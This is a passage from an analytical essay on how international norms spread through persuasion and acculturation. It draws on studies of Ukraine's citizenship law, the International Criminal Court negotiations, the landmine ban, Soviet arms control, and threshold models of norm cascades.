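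This contrast supports the conditions on privacy and low politicization, but not very strongly. Governments may have given delegates firmer instructions on minorities because they cared more about the subject, in which case the publicity resulted from fixed positions rather than causing them. The working party also included several of the members who already felt most European, so its small size was not its only advantage. Only two people changed their minds, though that may be enough when they are drafting a treaty.

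### Ukraine's novices and Germany's veterans

For *Why Comply?*, Checkel interviewed 85 people in Germany and Ukraine about the same European norms on citizenship, speaking to the same person twice where he could. Moscow had made the important decisions in Soviet times, so independent Ukraine had few officials who knew the subject. Petro Chaliy, who ran the citizenship department in the president's office, had been an academic working on constitutional law and local government. Boris Tarasyuk, a deputy foreign minister with no clear views on citizenship, chaired a commission that met out of public view for two years and asked for advice at home and abroad. Council of Europe staff discussed the issues with both men's teams and avoided lecturing. Ukraine adopted a definition of citizenship that did not depend on ethnicity and one of the more liberal minority laws in the former Soviet Union.

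Most of Checkel's interviewees described these exchanges as persuasion rather than bargaining. People may well prefer to remember being convinced, so he checked their accounts against other sources. Chaliy had told much the same story in newspaper articles and reports. Much of the learning took place in 1993 and early 1994, before Leonid Kuchma became president and Ukraine decided to seek closer ties with the West.

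But Tarasyuk's commission existed to get Ukraine admitted to the Council of Europe. The same reward had led Latvia to drop its citizenship quota, so the Ukrainian case does not separate the effect of persuasion from that of material pressure. Most plausibly, the prospect of membership got the officials to engage with the Council's experts, who could convince them what a good law looked like because they had so few opinions on citizenship. Kelley similarly credited softer efforts with helping to shape the content of Baltic laws.

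Persuading a handful of officials was enough because the Ukrainian state was centralized and largely cut off from public pressure. By the end of the 1990s, though, Ukraine was in trouble with the Council over the Crimean Tatars, the Russian language, its prisons and the death penalty. Checkel doesn't think the officials had returned to their old views, but the same insulation meant that nobody outside the government was pressing them to set up the offices that would apply the new laws, and they neglected to do it. As with Romania, the Council had also already given its main reward, by admitting Ukraine in 1995.

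Germany had the opposite conditions. Its citizenship law dated from 1913, its officials knew the subject well, and they worked under constant public scrutiny. Campaigners collected more than a million signatures for dual citizenship and cited the European norms in support. Chancellor Helmut Kohl was still warning against it in late 1997. A few younger members of his party said discussions with immigrant groups had made them reconsider, but the law changed only in 1999, after an election replaced the government. A norm can spread through a state this way without persuading any of the people who first opposed it.

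### Private rooms and public platforms

Checkel's evidence suggests that persuaders should meet officials in small groups, away from the press. Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink argued nearly the reverse in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). They claimed that leaders who talk about human rights in public become trapped by their own words and eventually come to believe them.

Risse describes the trap in stages. A government accused of abuses first denies that the norm applies to it and calls its critics foreigners or terrorists. When it starts to lose aid or standing under pressure, it accepts the norm in words but disputes the particular charges. The critics can then ask why it keeps violating a rule it claims to support. The government answers that the incidents were isolated, the critics present evidence of more, and the argument becomes detailed and legalistic. Eventually the two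 sides come to treat each other as worth answering, and the government's conduct improves.

Indonesia went through most of these stages. In November 1991, a United Nations investigator of torture witnessed a massacre by Indonesian forces in East Timor. Indonesia's delegate later told the UN Human Rights Commission that his country wanted to learn from the investigator's visit. By 1996 the government was giving the Commission a detailed list of its measures against abuses. In Morocco, King Hassan II had long dismissed human rights criticism as interference. In 1990 he created a human rights commission to "purify the face of Morocco", and two years later he told the UN General Assembly that the principles of the Universal Declaration reflected fourteen centuries of Moroccan values. Violations then fell substantially.

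These histories don't show how leaders come to believe what they say. Checkel objects that nobody has explained how a speech made for tactical reasons turns into a conviction, or shown that it ever does. Goodman and Jinks suggest that the discomfort of speaking insincerely brings about the change, but a leader can also relieve that discomfort by deciding that the speech was only politics. Indonesia is poor evidence for such a change. The serious reforms began after an economic crisis and a mobilized opposition had forced President Suharto out, and although his words had helped his opponents, there is no sign that he came to believe them.

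Morocco is a better case, since the king liberalized even though nobody at home was threatening his rule. But his stated concern was how the country looked, and he presented it as belonging among the civilized nations, which sounds more like acculturation than persuasion. Risse himself says that such governments are forced into the dialogue and then behave "as if they were engaged in a true moral discourse". He also reports that governments that began to argue later improved, while those that did not kept up their abuses. Spilker and Böhmelt's objection to the trade agreement findings applies here too, since governments that already meant to reform would presumably find it easier to argue in good faith.

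Risse's consistency test is of limited help in telling persuaded governments from cynical ones. The governments in his cases at first said one thing to the UN and another at home, and their statements later converged. But journalists and campaigners report to each audience what was said to the other, so a cynical government would also learn to be consistent. A leader who defends the norm in closed meetings, or still follows it once outside attention has faded, would be better evidence of persuasion. The negotiations that created the International Criminal Court allow a closer look because diplomats there argued both in public and in private.

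Some scholars of arguing reply that officials' words are enough and that what they really think does not matter. This baffles Checkel, because the same scholars claim that better arguments change preferences. He also thinks belief affects how long compliance lasts, because someone who complies for advantage will recalculate when the advantages change.

The two camps may partly be measuring different things. Checkel says his claim concerns the near term, and allows that years of public talk might lead officials to act and speak as though they had been persuaded. A private meeting can change an official's mind within months, but it leaves no outsiders who can hold the government to the result, as Ukraine found. A small group whose members trust each other can also talk itself into a bad idea, and closed expert dialogues on AI share this risk. Public commitments give outsiders something to enforce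 whether or not anyone believes in them, but make it more embarrassing for an official to admit having been wrong.

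## Persuasion tested in treaty negotiations

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression when national courts are unwilling or unable to act. Governments agreed to create it in 1998, even though it limited their authority, its benefits to them were uncertain and the United States opposed it. In *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, Deitelhoff (2009) attributes the agreement to persuasion, arguing that many governments came to want a strong court because of arguments they heard during the negotiations. She also quantifies this process, which Checkel had studied in small committees.

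### How a weak court became a strong one

Negotiators started from a draft that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 1994. Under the draft, only a state or the Security Council could bring a case. For every crime except genocide, the court would need separate consent from the states concerned, even if they had joined the court. It would also need the Council's approval to prosecute anyone over a conflict the Council was handling as a threat to peace. Any of the five permanent members could therefore have used its veto to protect itself or an ally.

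The permanent members mostly wanted to keep something close to this. A rival bloc, the like-minded group, wanted a court that could act without permission from the governments it might investigate. Canada was prominent in the group, which grew to about 60 states by 1998. A coalition of campaigning organizations gave the group legal papers and lent lawyers to some of the smaller delegations.

Defenders of the draft appealed to what Deitelhoff calls "political reality", arguing that a court would fail unless it respected sovereignty and accommodated powerful states. The like-minded states appealed to the "public interest", arguing that the court would serve the whole international community and so had to be independent. The first argument made a Council veto look like a sensible concession, while the second made it look like a way for powerful states to block cases against themselves. As the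 talks went on, speakers appealed less to political reality and more to the public interest.

In 1997 the like-minded states and the campaigners took the debate to regional conferences. Many small states could not afford to send specialists to weeks of meetings in New York, so the conferences brought in officials who had taken little part before. In September, legal experts from southern Africa met in Pretoria and endorsed an independent prosecutor. Deitelhoff takes this as evidence that weaker parties can make persuasion more likely by changing the setting of a negotiation and the norms that speakers appeal to.

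She coded the positions that states took in their speeches on three disputed issues.

| Issue | 1994 draft | 1998 treaty | Support for the stronger court, 1996 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Acts only on a request from a state or the Security Council | Can open an investigation independently, if judges agree | 16% to 80% |
| Jurisdiction | Needs separate consent, except for genocide | Automatic when a state joins | 28% to 73% |
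| Security Council | Must approve cases about conflicts it is handling | Can suspend a case for a year at a time | Barely changed |

In Rome on 17 July 1998, 120 states voted for the treaty creating the International Criminal Court, 21 abstained and 7 voted against, including the United States, China and Israel. Britain and France voted in favour, but probably not mainly because argument had persuaded them. Britain had joined the like-minded group after a change of government in 1997, and France had won a clause that let new members refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years.

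### Did governments change their minds?

States that spoke in 1998 but not in 1996 could account for nearly all of the rise in support for an independent prosecutor, even if no government changed its mind. Support went from 4 of 25 coded positions in 1996 to about 69 of 86 in 1998. If each position belongs to a different state, at least 61 of the states in the 1998 figure were not in the 1996 one. Suppose all 25 early speakers spoke again with the same views, and every newcomer wanted an independent prosecutor. Support would then have reached 65 of 86, or 76 percent. New speakers could account for the whole rise if a few early opponents said nothing in 1998.

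This is the worst case for Deitelhoff's argument. Many of the newcomers may have had no considered view in 1996 and formed one at the regional conferences. That would still be persuasion, but the easier kind that Checkel saw among Ukraine's novices. A fairer test would follow the same states through both years and count how many changed position.

A smaller problem is that one person coded all the speeches. A speech that praises an independent prosecutor "with appropriate safeguards" could count for either side, and a second coder might have classified some of these speeches differently. But such errors would not by themselves produce a rise of 64 percentage points, unless the coder read the later speeches more generously than the earlier ones.

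Few speakers changed their position on Security Council control, which is harder to interpret. This counts somewhat against the idea that speakers were just following the general mood, because the mood should have affected all three issues. But the public interest argument applies at least as strongly to Council control as to the other two issues, yet it persuaded few speakers there. The text changed anyway through a compromise from Singapore, so negotiators can evidently rewrite an important clause without persuading many people. The draft required the Council to vote before a case could go ahead, whereas the treaty requires a vote to suspend one, so a permanent member can no longer stop a case on its own.

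Deitelhoff cannot observe what governments wanted, so she infers that their interests changed by ruling out other explanations. She has a good case against material pressure from great powers, since the most powerful state in the negotiations was pushing the other way. But ruling out explanations works only if none are left, and several remain. Many states had little to fear from the court, because it acts only when national courts do not, and they had working courts and no troops abroad. Some new democracies may have wanted it to restrain their own future rulers. Other states may have followed their neighbours, which would be acculturation.

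Bower suggests in *Arguing With Law* that a government can also win an argument by leaving its opponents with no position they can comfortably defend in public. A diplomat who still thinks the great powers should control the court may stop saying so because it sounds like defending the powerful. Public speeches would then show the same shift from political reality to the public interest, though nobody had changed their mind. To tell whether delegates had been persuaded, we would need the instructions they received from home or a record of what they said in private.

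Argument probably helped many undecided governments work out what they wanted, but the percentages are poor evidence that it won over many opponents.

### The powers that stayed outside

The Americans' main objection was that the court could try an American soldier for a crime committed in a member state, even if the United States had not joined. The arguments they heard in Rome did not change their position. President Clinton signed the treaty in 2000 without recommending ratification, and the Bush administration renounced the signature in 2002. It then threatened to block the renewal of United Nations peacekeeping in Bosnia unless the Security Council protected peacekeepers from non-member states. The Council granted a one-year exemption and renewed it once, but in 2004 the United States dropped its request for another because it lacked the votes.

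Bower argues that Washington hurt its own case by defending the exemption in legal terms, because its opponents could then show that it had misread the law and was being hypocritical. They narrowed the exemption at first, and the United States never won lasting acceptance for it. The case offers some encouragement to people who rely on argument, but it shows other states refusing to go along with a great power rather than persuading one. The photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, published that spring, also made immunity harder to win that year.

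China and India never joined either. Russia signed in 2000, never ratified, and withdrew its signature in 2016. Together with the United States, these countries have about two-fifths of the world's people.

By late November 2026 the International Criminal Court had 125 members, but seven of them had begun the one-year process of leaving, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). Four of the seven started after July, when the United States launched a campaign to dismantle the court. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that an American official telephoned Chad on 23 July to ask it to reconsider its membership, and that Chad announced its departure four days later. The other three, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, had announced their exits in 2025 and accused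 the court of "neocolonial repression". Hungary also announced its exit in 2025, but its parliament voted to stay after an election brought in a new government. Ukraine joined in 2025.

So 118 members have not moved to leave, despite open pressure from the world's most powerful country. They may be committed to the court, but staying has done most of them little harm so far. In October 2026 the United States announced sanctions on companies and individuals that provide services to the court, to take effect on 7 April 2027. Van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, found that members were shrugging off the sanctions in public, but several diplomats said in private that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified". This is another reason to be careful about inferring what states believe from their speeches.

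The court's reach is also uneven. Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, is in its custody awaiting trial, although his country left the court in 2019. Tajikistan did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2025, although it was still a full member and the court had issued a warrant for him in 2023.

### Moving the landmine talks out of Geneva

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines negotiated without the powers they had not persuaded. Governments usually discuss such treaties at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which had about 60 members in the mid-1990s and decides by consensus. If each of 60 members independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting a ban, the chance that all would accept would be only about 5 percent. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign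 a ban. They settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed in December.

Campaigners had also changed what the talks were about. In a disarmament forum, officials ask whether giving up a weapon would put their army at a disadvantage. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the Red Cross asked why armies could use a weapon that a child can set off as easily as a soldier, when the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) calls this kind of appeal to an existing rule "grafting". The appeal shifted the burden of proof onto the armies that wanted to keep their mines. The Red Cross then disputed the military case for mines with a 1996 study of past wars, which found that they had seldom made much difference to the outcome.

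The material explanation is that most signatories were giving up very little. Few had a hostile army across the border, and those with minefields could expect help clearing them. States with more use for mines, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas, tended to stay out. The United States asked in Oslo for an exception covering Korea, among other changes, and left when the other delegations refused.

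This explains which states signed better than it explains when they signed. Mines were no more useful to most of these countries in 1985, when hardly any government was proposing a ban. The end of the Cold War made mines less valuable in Europe, but that was several years before most European governments supported a ban. Campaigning and argument are the more likely reason for the sudden change between 1994 and 1997.

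Later events fit the material explanation better. Five states that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided to leave the treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Perhaps the campaigners had persuaded officials in these states that mines were useless, and the officials changed their minds after seeing the fighting in Ukraine. But if these governments had ever believed that mines were wrong even when useful, they gave up that belief once they faced a serious threat again.

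The ban has had some influence on states outside it. The United States had already stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and it used almost none for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But in 2024 it sent them to Ukraine.

### Scientists and Soviet arms control

The Soviet Union is the best candidate for a superpower that changed course because of argument. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces the influence of scientists from both sides of the Cold War who met, many of them through the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. They discussed missile defence, among other subjects. Suppose a country believes that 100 of its warheads must be able to reach an enemy to deter an attack. If the enemy builds a defence that stops half of them, the country will want 200, so both sides spend more and neither is safer.

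Soviet officials at first found this argument perverse. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Evangelista partly credits Soviet physicists, who had discussed the problem with American colleagues for years and could explain it at home. But by 1969 the United States was preparing to build its own defence with better technology, so a Soviet leader who had never accepted the theory could still have seen mutual limits as a good bargain.

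In the 1980s the scientists had a more receptive leader in Mikhail Gorbachev. One of his advisers, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, knew many American arms control specialists. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, although the United States continued its own. In 1986 Velikhov helped arrange for American scientists to install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This showed that outsiders could monitor a test ban from Soviet soil. Soviet scientists also argued that their country did not need to copy President Reagan's missile defence programme, because cheap countermeasures would defeat it.

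Thomas Risse (then Risse-Kappen) argued in *Ideas Do Not Float Freely* (1994) that such ideas matter only if they reach people with power. In the Soviet Union, outsiders had trouble getting a hearing, but once Gorbachev was listening they did not need to convince many others. In the United States, they could get a hearing more easily but had more trouble changing policy, because so many people had a say. Checkel saw the same advantage of centralization in Ukraine.

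Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth gave the main rival explanation in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). They argued that the Soviet economy was stagnating under a huge military burden, so any sensible leader would have looked for ways to reduce the competition. This explains why Moscow wanted to cut back better than it explains why Gorbachev unilaterally stopped testing for 18 months or let foreigners with instruments near a secret site. But a pause in testing required little sacrifice and made good propaganda, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 when the United States would not join in. Much of the evidence for the scientists' influence also comes from the scientists, who had reason to remember it as large. Economic trouble seems to have made Soviet leaders look for a way out of the competition, and the scientists seem to have influenced which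 one they took, though these sources can't prove it.

### Whom argument reached

In the court and landmine negotiations, argument worked best on governments that were undecided or had little to lose. There were enough of these governments to write strong treaties once the great powers could no longer block the agreements. But the states most likely to fight wars abroad mostly stayed out of the court, and the armies with the most use for mines mostly kept them. The number of signatures therefore overstates how much the treaties changed states' conduct.

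The Soviet case shows that argument can persuade a great power, but it took years of private contact, advisers whom the leader trusted, and an economic reason to listen. Persuading one side was also not enough. Gorbachev's test moratorium ended because Washington did not reciprocate, and in 2002 the United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty whose logic American scientists had spent years explaining to their Soviet colleagues.

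Large majorities of weaker states can still put pressure on powerful states that stay outside a treaty, as the United States found when it could no longer get enough votes for its peacekeeping exemption. But that pressure works through a country's standing, not through persuasion.

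## Acculturation: status, imitation and the pressure to conform

Balcerzak notes in a review of Goodman and Jinks's 2013 book that acculturation depends more on a country's relationship with a group than on the content of the norm. It can therefore spread bad norms as easily as good ones. In the late nineteenth century, for example, European governments wanted colonies partly because respectable powers had them.

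### Copying, belonging and ranking

Acculturation covers at least three processes. One is mimicry, in which officials copy what others do, usually because they don't know what else to do. The eastern European newcomers to the Council of Europe's nationality committee often did this. Officials who mimic don't need an audience, and they may stop copying once they have learned the job.

Identification means following a rule because that is what countries like one's own do. An official who thinks of their country as a liberal state will feel that certain practices are out of the question, even if nobody abroad would notice them.

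The pursuit of status does need an audience, because officials want others to rank their country higher. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, cite research suggesting that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it was less secure about its position as a political leader. They also cite work on developing countries that may buy advanced weapons more for prestige than for fighting. Adopting a norm brings less distinction as more countries adopt it, so the 150th government to sign a treaty only avoids the embarrassment of staying out.

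Officials can feel that embarrassment without outside pressure, because it is uncomfortable to differ from everyone around you. Outsiders can add to it with praise and shame, which campaigners now often deliver through published rankings. The psychologist Solomon Asch ran experiments in the 1950s that help separate the two pressures. He asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants gave the wrong answer about a third of the time. But when they could write their answers privately, they almost never did, according to a Macmillan psychology textbook. Most of them had apparently feared other people's disapproval rather than doubted what they saw.

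Inner discomfort probably matters more when the right answer is unclear. Finnemore and Sikkink note that people rely on the group even more in ambiguous situations. It is much harder to judge whether a country needs a science ministry than to judge the length of a line.

### What makes the pull stronger

Goodman and Jinks expect conformity to become more likely as the reference group becomes more important to the target, as it grows, and as the target has more contact with it. This closely resembles a theory in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latane and Wolf, 1981), in which influence is the product of a group's strength, its immediacy and its number of members. Because the three are multiplied, a group has no influence if any of them is zero, so a hundred governments would have no influence on an official who never deals with them.

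LibreTexts' *Situational Determinants Of Conformity* also explains that each additional member adds less pressure to conform as the group grows. Suppose the pressure increases with the square root of the number of countries that have adopted a norm. Going from one country to four would double the pressure, but doubling it again would require a total of sixteen.

Britain's record on the Genocide Convention fits this fairly well. In 1948 the British had few allies in resisting a treaty, and a Home Office minute expressed concern about the charge that "we alone of members of the United Nations" would do nothing to discourage genocide. Britain voted for the convention that December but did not ratify it until 1970. By 1952 the convention had 38 parties, including Australia and Canada but not the United States, and British officials cited the American absence as a reason to wait. The reference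 group for ratification was smaller than for the vote and lacked its most important member, so the pressure to conform was weaker. Ratifying also had more practical consequences than voting, so the weaker pressure only partly explains the delay.

### Why governments grow alike

The sociology behind acculturation began with schools, hospitals and firms. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why these organizations keep many procedures that do nothing for efficiency. They argued that an organization survives partly by having the features that people expect of a proper school or hospital. Their idea of decoupling is that staff keep the expected procedures separate from the real work, because following every procedure to the letter would disrupt that work.

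In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organizations in the same field become more alike. Funders and regulators demand it, managers copy successful rivals when they are unsure what to do, and staff bring the same habits from the same professional training. Funders' demands are a form of material pressure, so similarity alone doesn't prove acculturation.

Meyer and his colleagues then applied the idea to states, in what sociologists call world polity research. On this view, a government sets up an education ministry or a statistics office largely because modern states have them. In a well-known example, Finnemore found that many governments, including some with hardly any scientists to administer, created science ministries after UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, began recommending them.

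Researchers test such claims with event-history analysis. They follow every country that has not yet adopted a policy and estimate the chance that it will do so in the next year. If 40 countries deny women the vote in January and two of them grant it by December, the rate for that year is 5 percent. They then look for factors that increase the rate, such as wealth, a domestic women's movement or the number of countries that have already adopted the policy.

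Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), in *Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, studied women's suffrage in 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. They found that domestic political and organizational factors mattered less as the century went on, and international links mattered more. Finnemore and Sikkink, who rely on this study, put the turning point at 1930, when countries began giving women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. No country had done so before. In the 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, 20 countries adopted women's suffrage, or about one every four years. Some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, or more than two a year.

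Part of that acceleration has other causes. Former colonies often wrote votes for women into their first constitutions, which is easier than changing a system in which only men vote. Japanese women won the vote in 1945 under American occupation. The political scientist Teele argues that in the many countries that extended the vote to women gradually, politicians facing competition supported reform when they expected women to vote for their party, and suffrage movements helped them judge whether women would. This may describe the early adopters better than the later ones, but a government can appear to follow a world trend when its leaders are seeking votes at home.

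Frank, Hironaka and Schofer, in *The Nation-State and the Natural Environment over the Twentieth Century*, ran event-history analyses of five signs that a country had taken up environmental protection: national parks, local chapters of international environmental associations, memberships in intergovernmental environmental bodies, laws requiring environmental impact assessments, and environment ministries. They found that the worldwide spread of the idea that states are responsible for nature explained all five better than the usual explanation, which is that countries act when they are polluted enough to need protection and rich enough to pay for it. This was especially true in countries with many ties to international organizations. But a government can have all five and still have badly polluted rivers, so the results explain the spread of environmental institutions better than the protection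 of the environment.

Even a clear international effect may not be acculturation. In *International Politics and the Spread of Quotas for Women in Legislatures*, Bush (2011) studies quotas that more than 100 countries have adopted, often where women have low status. She finds that international influence and inducements best explain their adoption in developing countries. Some countries adopted quotas during postwar peace operations. Others, especially those that depended on foreign aid, did so because democracy promoters had come to value them. A researcher whose statistical model counted only earlier adopters could mistake the effect of donors' money for peer pressure.

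### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life cycle of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" persuade some governments to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was one. After seeing the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the Red Cross, which had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war.

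The second stage is a "norm cascade", in which many more governments quickly adopt the norm, including some with no domestic campaign for it. Finnemore and Sikkink think leaders do this to belong, to be well thought of and to look legitimate. Legitimacy abroad helps at home, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries think of it. The theory therefore predicts that governments will be most receptive when their authority at home is shaky. In the third stage, officials take the norm for granted. Professional training helps, since an army lawyer who learned the Geneva Conventions as a student has no reason to question the ban on attacking medics.

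A tipping point separates the first two stages. Finnemore and Sikkink say norms rarely reach it before about a third of states have adopted them. In 1930, twenty countries had women's suffrage, roughly a third of those that existed. About 60 countries, also roughly a third, supported a landmine ban in May 1997, and twice as many signed it that December. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states' support matters more than others'. France and Britain, which both produced mines, decided to support the ban in mid-1997, and South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments.

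The one-third figure comes mostly from norms that succeeded, so it may be less reliable as a forecast. Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it.

### How a few hesitant states can stop a cascade

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple explanation of crowd behavior. Each person joins in once enough others have, and people differ in how many others that takes. The same model works for states, which differ in how many others must adopt a norm before they do.

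Suppose there are 100 states. Campaigners persuade 10 of them to adopt a norm. Another 10 will adopt it once 10 states have, another 10 once 20 have, and so on up to the last 10, which wait for 90. Let *F*(*x*) be the number of states that need *x* or fewer earlier adopters, including the 10 that need none. If *x* states have adopted the norm so far, it spreads while *F*(*x*) is greater than *x* and stops when the two are equal. Here *F*(10) is 20, *F*(20) is 30, and all 100 states eventually adopt the norm.

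Now suppose five of the states that would have moved at 10 decide to wait for 20 instead.

| Round | Adopters with the original thresholds | Adopters when five states are more hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 15 |

In the second case, only five states join after the first ten. Every remaining state is waiting for at least 20, so the norm stalls at 15. Yet 95 of the 100 states have the same thresholds in both cases. An observer who saw only the results would probably conclude that the norm was popular in one case and unpopular in the other. Campaigners in the second case could still rescue the norm by persuading any five holdouts directly, because that would bring the total to 20 and the rest would follow.

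The tipping point depends on where states' thresholds cluster, so it need not be a third. Suppose that, of 100 states, 20 adopt a norm out of conviction, 50 wait until 34 have adopted it, and 30 will adopt it only if campaigners persuade them. If campaigners persuade 13 of the 30, the total reaches 33 and no other state follows, but persuading one more brings in the 50 that were waiting and raises the total to 84.

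Real officials also watch some states more closely than others. A norm can spread through Europe and Latin America without affecting a government that compares itself only with its neighbours in the Gulf. A worldwide count of the states that have adopted a norm may therefore hide a cascade that has finished in one region and stalled in another.

Cascades can also run backwards. Suppose that, in the example where all 100 states adopted the norm, states also leave when fewer than their threshold number of others remain. If five of the ten persuaded states leave, everyone else stays, because even the most hesitant states still see more than 90 others. But if all ten leave along with two of the next group, only 88 remain. The states that had waited for 90 then leave, followed by those that had waited for 80, and so on until none are left. So the few recent departures from the landmine treaty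 and the International Criminal Court need not cause others to leave, but a somewhat larger number might. In practice, governments probably leave less readily than they join, because leaving attracts attention and because officials who take a norm for granted no longer check how many others follow it.

### Empty promises

The most serious objection to relying on acculturation is that governments may adopt only the visible part of a norm. Signing a treaty pleases foreign diplomats, who rarely see how the police treat prisoners. Guatemala ratified the first of six major human rights treaties in 1982 and had ratified all of them by 1992, but its abuses were extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, found more generally that very repressive states tend to ratify these treaties about as often as states with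 good records.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, examined what happens after ratification in 153 states between 1976 and 1999. They rated repression on much the same five-level scale as Hafner-Burton's study of trade agreements, taking the ratings mostly from US State Department reports, and used the same kinds of controls. They related these ratings to the number of core treaties a state had ratified and the number of international nongovernmental organizations its citizens belonged to.

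States that had ratified more treaties respected rights less, with a coefficient of −0.069 per treaty on the model's underlying scale. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this "radical decoupling" and suggest that a government can use ratification as a shield, because critics find it harder to press a country that has already signed. But they acknowledge they cannot tell whether ratification made governments worse or merely failed to stop those that were already getting worse. When they allowed for differences between years, the estimate shrank to −0.034 and was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that ratification helped by itself, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

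Ties to international organizations went with better behaviour. In the main model, a thousand extra memberships went with a score about 0.3 better on the same scale, slightly more than enough to offset four treaties. This is the paradox in the paper's title. Governments make promises they don't mean, the promises help to make human rights a standard that everyone claims to accept, and activists use the standard against them. However, a government that jails activists is also likely to have fewer citizens in international organizations, so some of the causation may run the other way. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui got much the same result using the previous year's memberships, but this doesn't rule out reverse causation, because repressive governments usually stay repressive from one year to the next.

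The ratings are also a problem, because monitoring organizations have become stricter over time, as Fariss (2017) argues in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*. Suppose a monitor in 1980 counts only killings and disappearances, while its successor in 1995 also counts beatings in custody. A country that has stopped the killings but not the beatings could get the same rating in both years. Because ratifications increased over the same period, stricter monitoring would make treaties look useless or harmful. After correcting for this, Fariss finds that states that ratify treaties respect human rights more. Stricter monitoring would also help explain why Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's negative result faded when they allowed for differences between years. They had checked 15 countries and found no pattern of the State Department writing more about torture after a country ratified the torture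 convention, but the length of a report doesn't show how strict its author was. Fariss's result still doesn't show that ratification caused the improvement, since governments that plan to reform may be more willing to sign.

### Can a hollow commitment fill up?

Goodman and Jinks reply that commitments made only for show can become more substantial over time, because campaigners can cite them, audiences expect governments to honour them, and governments gradually get less credit for ratification alone.

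The best-known case of campaigners using such a commitment is probably the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet bloc accepted human rights language. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon formed groups that held their governments to the text. The police arrested many of them, so using a commitment in this way can take a long time to produce results, and the people who do it may suffer greatly.

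Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's findings support this reply less than they seem to. They estimated the effects of treaties and of organizational ties separately, and did not test whether ties helped more in countries that had ratified the treaties. They also expect activists to pressure both governments that have signed and those that have not. Activists may therefore need a widely accepted standard, but not an empty promise from their own government.

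The "civilizing force of hypocrisy" can also affect other governments, because each insincere signature leaves reluctant governments with one fewer ally. In the threshold example, an insincere signature counts as much as a sincere one, so five hypocrites could restart the stalled cascade. Some of the governments that followed might be sincere, but they might also copy the hypocrisy, and the cascade would then produce 100 signatures and very little change. The force is weak where a government controls the press, since few people can complain about the gap between its words and its conduct.

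The claim that standards of proof rise contradicts Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's suggestion that ratification shields a government from criticism. Fariss's evidence supports Goodman and Jinks on monitors, who did become stricter. But monitors don't provide most of the rewards. If other governments keep congratulating a country for signing, it has little reason to do more. Repressive and law-abiding states ratify at similar rates, which suggests that signing alone still places little burden on a government.

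Acculturation is slow. Goodman and Jinks see this as partly an advantage, because they think acculturation produces lasting habits, and that persuasion and material pressure struggle to sustain change without it. They cite a 1977 experiment in which the sociologist Lynne Zucker asked people in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light moved, when it was actually still. Participants were more likely to adopt an inflated estimate and pass it on to newcomers when Zucker presented the setting as an organization with official roles. This shows that a formal setting can make an arbitrary belief persist, but the experiment lasted only a few rounds in a laboratory, and the participants had nothing to gain from changing their answers.

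### Whose norms spread?

Alvarez raises a different worry, that institutions based on acculturation could become "vehicles for neocolonialism". Powerful countries might set the norms and leave weaker ones to follow them.

Goodman and Jinks answer that acculturation imposes less than the alternatives, since material pressure uses rewards and punishments, and persuaders often frame their arguments manipulatively. They also point out that norms unwelcome to the powerful have spread the same way as others. Decolonization is the clearest example. Women's suffrage is another, because New Zealand, Australia and Finland led, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. They think powerful states that abused the process would also lose the trust that makes others want to imitate them.

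The historical evidence is the best part of this answer, and it shows that military power isn't necessary for setting a norm. It doesn't show that every culture has an equal chance of setting one, and Finnemore and Sikkink note that almost all the early leaders on suffrage were Western. The claim that acculturation imposes less is harder to accept. A government that bargains knows what it is giving up, and one that hears an argument can reject it, but officials who conform without weighing the merits may never notice that they had a choice. This also makes loss of trust an unreliable safeguard, because people who have learned to take an abuse for granted can't resent it.

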